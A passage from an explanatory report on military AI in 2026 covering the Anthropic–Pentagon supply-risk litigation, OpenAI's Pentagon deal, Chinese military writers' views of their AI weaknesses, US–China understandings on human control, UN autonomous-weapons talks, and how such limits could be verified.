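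### Two laws and two rulings

The case went to two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Lin's case involved a 2010 law on the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. She ruled that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, because the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

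The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier.

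At the May hearing, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao had called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every frontier model, so they are a poor reason to single out one company. They also support Anthropic's view that Claude is not ready to select human targets. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and later dissented.

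Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described different threats in its own words. The full court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

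The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. MeriTalk explained after the April decision that defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere, and that other government agencies can keep working with Anthropic. The administration is divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September, "We trust Anthropic." The next day Michael posted that the company was still a designated risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

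### The deal with OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and the principle of human responsibility for the use of force. That principle is looser than Anthropic's limit on weapons, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. But if Altman's account is right, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI fairly close to those it had rejected from Anthropic. The Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed mainly over who would interpret the limits.

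Amodei criticized the deal in an internal memo that soon leaked, calling OpenAI's promised safeguards "safety theater". The memo is weak evidence about how the safeguards work, because he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost its place. Despite the rivalry, some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

### China, rival suppliers and the speed of deployment

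Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when announcing the ban. They accused Anthropic of arrogance, left-wing ideology and endangering troops. The passages of Michael's memo that Lin quotes do not mention China either, though officials may have done so elsewhere. The idea of an AI race did play an indirect role, because the "any lawful use" order was part of the January strategy, which Hegseth justified by the need for speed.

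The appeals judges gave more weight to the war with Iran. When they refused to suspend the designation in April, they contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic's side made the clearest appeal to international competition. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complained that the blacklisting created uncertainty while American companies were "competing with global counterparts to lead in AI", according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

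There is better evidence that competition among suppliers weakened the limits. Hegseth could refuse Anthropic's terms partly because he had other vendors, and one of them signed the same day. This resembles the race models described earlier, in which a careful team loses to a less careful one, except that here the customer chose the winner. Anthropic kept its two limits, although it estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The larger effect may be that other companies now never ask for limits. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

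The war with Iran began the day after the ban, and the military kept using Claude to process targets because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article. Within days, several civilian agencies cut off access until Lin's March order suspended the ban. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government later argued in Lin's court that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products, and it is unclear whether they finished in time.

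There is also little sign that the dispute slowed the Pentagon's wider use of AI. GenAI.mil gained many users even though talks about adding Claude had failed. Anthropic's limits do not appear to have stopped any operation. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The dispute is limited evidence of race pressure because it was also about authority over contractors. If Hegseth had cared only about fielding the best models quickly, he could have kept Claude on terms the Pentagon had accepted for two years. Instead, he gave up a model he admired, and Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Hegseth could answer that an exception for one supplier would encourage others to ask for their own, and that negotiating each one would slow every later project.

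## China's view of its own weaknesses, and the limits it accepts

Many Chinese military writers believe the United States is ahead in military AI, much as many Americans fear China is. At the United Nations, China has sounded more willing than the United States to accept a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. But outsiders know very little about how the PLA tests and uses its systems, so they can't tell whether it accepts fewer limits in practice than the United States does. The two governments discussed restraint in 2026 but published no limit that either could check.

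### Complaints in 59 Chinese articles

*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study (Bresnick, 2024), reviewed 130 Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, defence-industry staff 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

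| Area | What authors complained about | What some of them proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Too little of it from combat, and too little sharing between services | Simulated data, methods that learn from small samples, help from commercial firms |
| Sensors | Lower quality than the best foreign ones, and trouble telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters | Large numbers of ordinary sensors, and state funding for better ones |
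| Communications | Links too slow for drone video and easy to jam | 5G, and networks that reorganise themselves when they lose a node |
| Cyber security | An enemy could corrupt training data or take control of a system | Networks that keep working after a break-in |
| Standards | Developers work in "scattered and chaotic conditions" | Shared designs and interchangeable parts |
| Testing | High costs and no common standards for AI | Standard test datasets and dedicated sites |
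| Trust | Users cannot see why software recommends an action | Restrictions and caution in using it |

Poor record-keeping is part of the data problem. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. The PLA has not fought a war recently, and several authors thought its exercises were too small and too gentle to replace combat data. A model trained on exercise data may behave differently in a real battle. Others doubted that even combat data would solve the problem, because enemy decoys make it hard to label what a sensor has detected.

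Weak testing matters more because the PLA wants its sensors, networks, software and weapons to work as one system. If an attack depends on five links that each work 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works only 59 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). Some of the authors therefore wanted developers to test each component alone and then the complete system, for instance one drone and then the swarm.

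Most of the Chinese authors Bresnick reviewed thought the United States was ahead in military AI, though he gives no count. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy" compared with other powers, which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. He calls the general mood an "inverse anxiety" to the American one, and his first example of the American anxiety is Chaillan's claim that the United States had already lost the race.

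Many of the same authors expected AI to help China catch up with the United States or overtake it. In 2017, Liu Guozhi, a PLA general, had called AI a "rare opportunity" to do so. China can therefore be ambitious about AI without being confident that it leads.

### Reasons to doubt the authors

Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they show what critics worried about but not how common those worries were. His search terms paired AI with "deterrence" and "strategic stability" as well as "weapon", which probably brought in more articles about danger than a search for drones or logistics would have.

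He counted many recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but an engineer who calls for better sensors may only want to improve sensors that are already good. Some authors also had something to gain. The harshest account of Chinese sensors came from the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, who wanted the state to fund companies that develop materials for advanced sensors.

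Official lines and secrecy also limit what Chinese experts can write about the PLA's weaknesses. The PLA's stated aim is to become a world-class force by the middle of the century, so an author can safely write that it isn't one yet. Naming a particular failed weapon would be riskier, and a censor might remove the article. Civilian academics rarely see secret programmes, and officers who do see them cannot describe them. Authors seeking money tend to exaggerate weaknesses and censorship tends to hide them, so it isn't obvious whether the articles overstate or understate the PLA's problems. Bresnick thinks the authors were unlikely to mislead on purpose, since they were writing for other Chinese experts.

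A bigger problem is that nearly all the articles came out before ChatGPT, and most before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. Bresnick's undated article *China Bets Big on Military AI* adds dependence on foreign chips and a possible shortage of skilled staff to the list of weaknesses. By March 2026, he and two CSET colleagues were writing in *Foreign Affairs* about China's rapid push to bring AI into its forces, according to CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). The two views are compatible, because an army can start behind and improve quickly. The PLA's purchase requests from 2023 and 2024 show that it was trying to fix several of the old weaknesses, but not whether it succeeded.

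Chinese diplomats have been less candid than the journal authors. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military use of AI had become an "irreversible trend". Such speeches reflect what Beijing wants other governments to hear, so they are poor evidence of what PLA officers think of their equipment. The case that China still considers itself behind in late 2026 therefore depends mostly on articles at least four years old.

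American statements about falling behind deserve the same suspicion. Officials who warn of a gap are often asking for money, as the Air Force was during the missile gap, and some members of the NSCAI had commercial interests. A president who wants credit, however, has reason to claim a lead. In September 2026 President Trump declared that "[w]e are leading China, and all others", as Rendall and colleagues note.

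Outsiders can check American complaints about American weaknesses against audits, contracts and court records, but they have much less evidence for checking American claims about Chinese strength. Chinese authors have a similar problem when they assess the United States. Several relied on publicly reported American tests, and they may have overestimated American capability because the Pentagon publicises its successes more readily than its failures.

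### What Chinese writers say about human control

Bresnick found more caution about AI weapons than some American accounts suggest, and cites the NSCAI's report as one such account. Chinese authors warned that AI could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, might attack its own side, and could raise false alarms that start or widen a war. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* summarises the fear as "rapid, uncontrollable" escalation, possibly including nuclear weapons.

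Most of them appeared to favour developing the weapons, because they saw AI as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war, and few concluded that China should hold back. They also objected to unreliable systems, because soldiers who distrust a system will use it badly or not at all. This practical caution could still produce real safeguards, though mainly ones that protect a weapon's users rather than civilians.

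Some authors expected commanders to reject advice that the software could not explain, while others feared that they would follow it too readily. Bresnick thinks the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit its use of decision-support systems. A general who insists on approving every important action leaves less to the software. But centralised command is not a dependable safeguard, because a general who doesn't trust junior officers might prefer software to their judgment. That distrust is part of the reason the PLA wants the software.

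### Official positions and missing records

China's public statements favour limits. In 2021 its arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI and urged great powers to "exercise restraint" in developing AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". It did not say what those conditions were or who would decide whether they had been met.

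China uses a much narrower definition than the usual one. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it described an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon needs all five features to qualify, as many readers assume, almost no existing weapon does. Russia's V2U drone, for example, apparently chooses its own targets, but nothing suggests that it keeps learning in flight. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so China could accept a ban based on this definition without giving up much.

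The United States has published more detailed rules. The next table separates rules from what outsiders know about practice.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a published rule on autonomous weapons? | Yes, Directive 3000.09 | Diplomatic statements in favour of human control, but no known public equivalent of the directive |
| Do the armed forces test AI properly? | Unevenly, according to auditors | Unknown, though authors complained of missing standards up to 2022 |
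| Have AI systems caused accidents? | Yes, including two with drone boats in 2025 | No comparable public record |
| Who can publish criticism? | Auditors, courts, members of Congress and the press | Mainly authors in journals that the state can censor |

The PLA may have had accidents with autonomous systems even though none are on the public record. If China and the United States each had 20 serious accidents, and the press learned of half the American ones and none of the Chinese ones, the public count would be ten to nil and China would look far safer than it was. The lack of reports doesn't show that the PLA is reckless either, since its engineers may test carefully without disclosing it.

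The claim that China accepts fewer limits is therefore partly right. The PLA faces much less outside scrutiny, so it can more easily hide a bad test or a mistaken attack. It is unknown whether its commanders give machines more freedom than American commanders do.

### The September dialogue and the November understanding

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. A weaker state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might find automation attractive.

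*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. If a software fault made a Chinese drone ram an American ship, Beijing could use the channel to explain within minutes, before Washington treated the collision as an attack, though Washington would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

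The public announcement did not commit either side to report its accidents, and the channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from US defence secretary Lloyd Austin after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Each government will at least know whether the other replies, so the channel is easier to judge than a promise about weapons.

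Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On his return, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's own account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). This phrase is broader and doesn't mention a military rule.

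Without a text, Bessent's words are the closest thing to terms. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Three of these terms would need a definition:

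- **"SI"** may not include small recognition programs, so a drone that finds its own targets with a free image detector could fall outside the understanding.
- **"Involved"** could mean studying each target for an hour or approving a list of a thousand in a morning. People approved the American targets in Iran, including the school in Minab.
- **"Major"** could exclude a single drone strike or a cyber attack, even one that starts a larger fight.

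Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's wording would probably let both armed forces carry on as they are. The understanding may still have some value as a public standard, because if either side announced an attack run entirely by AI, the other could accuse it of breaking its word.

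### The UN decision of 21 November

The UN talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In September 2026 they reached consensus on a non-binding text, according to OECD's *128 Countries Agree on Non-Binding Framework to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and human rights groups complained that the text weakened protection for civilians.

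In November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots put the number at 130, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). That is more countries than belong to the convention, so the count must include some that don't.

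Members decide by consensus, which lets any one of them block a proposal. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia held up formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In March, bdnews24 (2026) reported that the United States and Russia had long argued that existing law was enough.

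Early on 21 November the members agreed, as a compromise, that a group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the rules the group suggests could be binding or optional. The decision starts the drafting but doesn't require anyone to finish a treaty, and it restricts no weapon in the meantime. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

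China was among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. Western states disagreed with one another. Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats named Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel as resisting binding rules alongside the United States. France wanted a document with some binding parts, and Germany preferred an unspecified "international instrument".

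China's support for a treaty is weak evidence of restraint. Russia was almost certain to block a treaty, so China risked little by supporting one, and it could still insist on its narrow definition later. China also prefers to negotiate under the convention, where it has a veto, and its working paper for the November 2025 meeting praised the convention's "irreplaceable role" (China, 2025). Even so, the NSCAI dismissed a treaty because it expected Russia and China to break their promises, but in 2026 the United States was unwilling to make such a promise itself.

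### What either side could verify

None of the 2026 arrangements provides for inspections.

| Arrangement | What it asks of states | What another state could check |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | To meet, and to have a way to discuss AI incidents | Whether officials meet and reply, but not whether they disclose every accident |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November | On Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in military decisions | Almost nothing |
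| UN decision, 21 November | To take part in drafting and report in 2028 | Attendance and the drafts, but no weapons |

Human control is hard to verify because it depends on software and on what people do. One drone may be programmed to wait for approval and another with the same hardware to attack alone, and a technician could switch either drone's mode after an inspector left. Captured drones can provide more evidence. Some V2Us, for example, had no modem through which an operator could approve an attack. But this evidence arrives after a war has started, and a drone with a modem may still attack without approval.

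Detection matters because it changes the value of cheating. Suppose that breaking a limit brings a gain *G*, and that a state caught doing so pays a cost *C*. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating pays when

G > p × C

If satellites are 90 per cent likely to spot an illegal missile site, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter a state from building one. If inspectors have only a 5 per cent chance of finding a hidden software mode, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain. A government that expects its rival to cheat will also be reluctant to limit itself. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" after the United States and China both declined to sign an international declaration on military AI in 2026. In such a dilemma, each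 side does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither broke it.

Computer logs could help after an accident. A state could record who approved each attack in a log that reveals any later editing, then show the other side the relevant entry. But this would expose some secrets, and the entry would prove only that someone pressed a button, not that they had checked the target. The state could also leave its worst attacks out of the log.

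In 2024, Bresnick thought binding agreements on military AI would be difficult, and suggested talks on AI in nuclear command, common testing standards, and confidence-building measures. Testing standards look the most practical because they depend least on trust. A navy that learns a better way to find faults in its drones gains from using it even if its rival doesn't adopt it.
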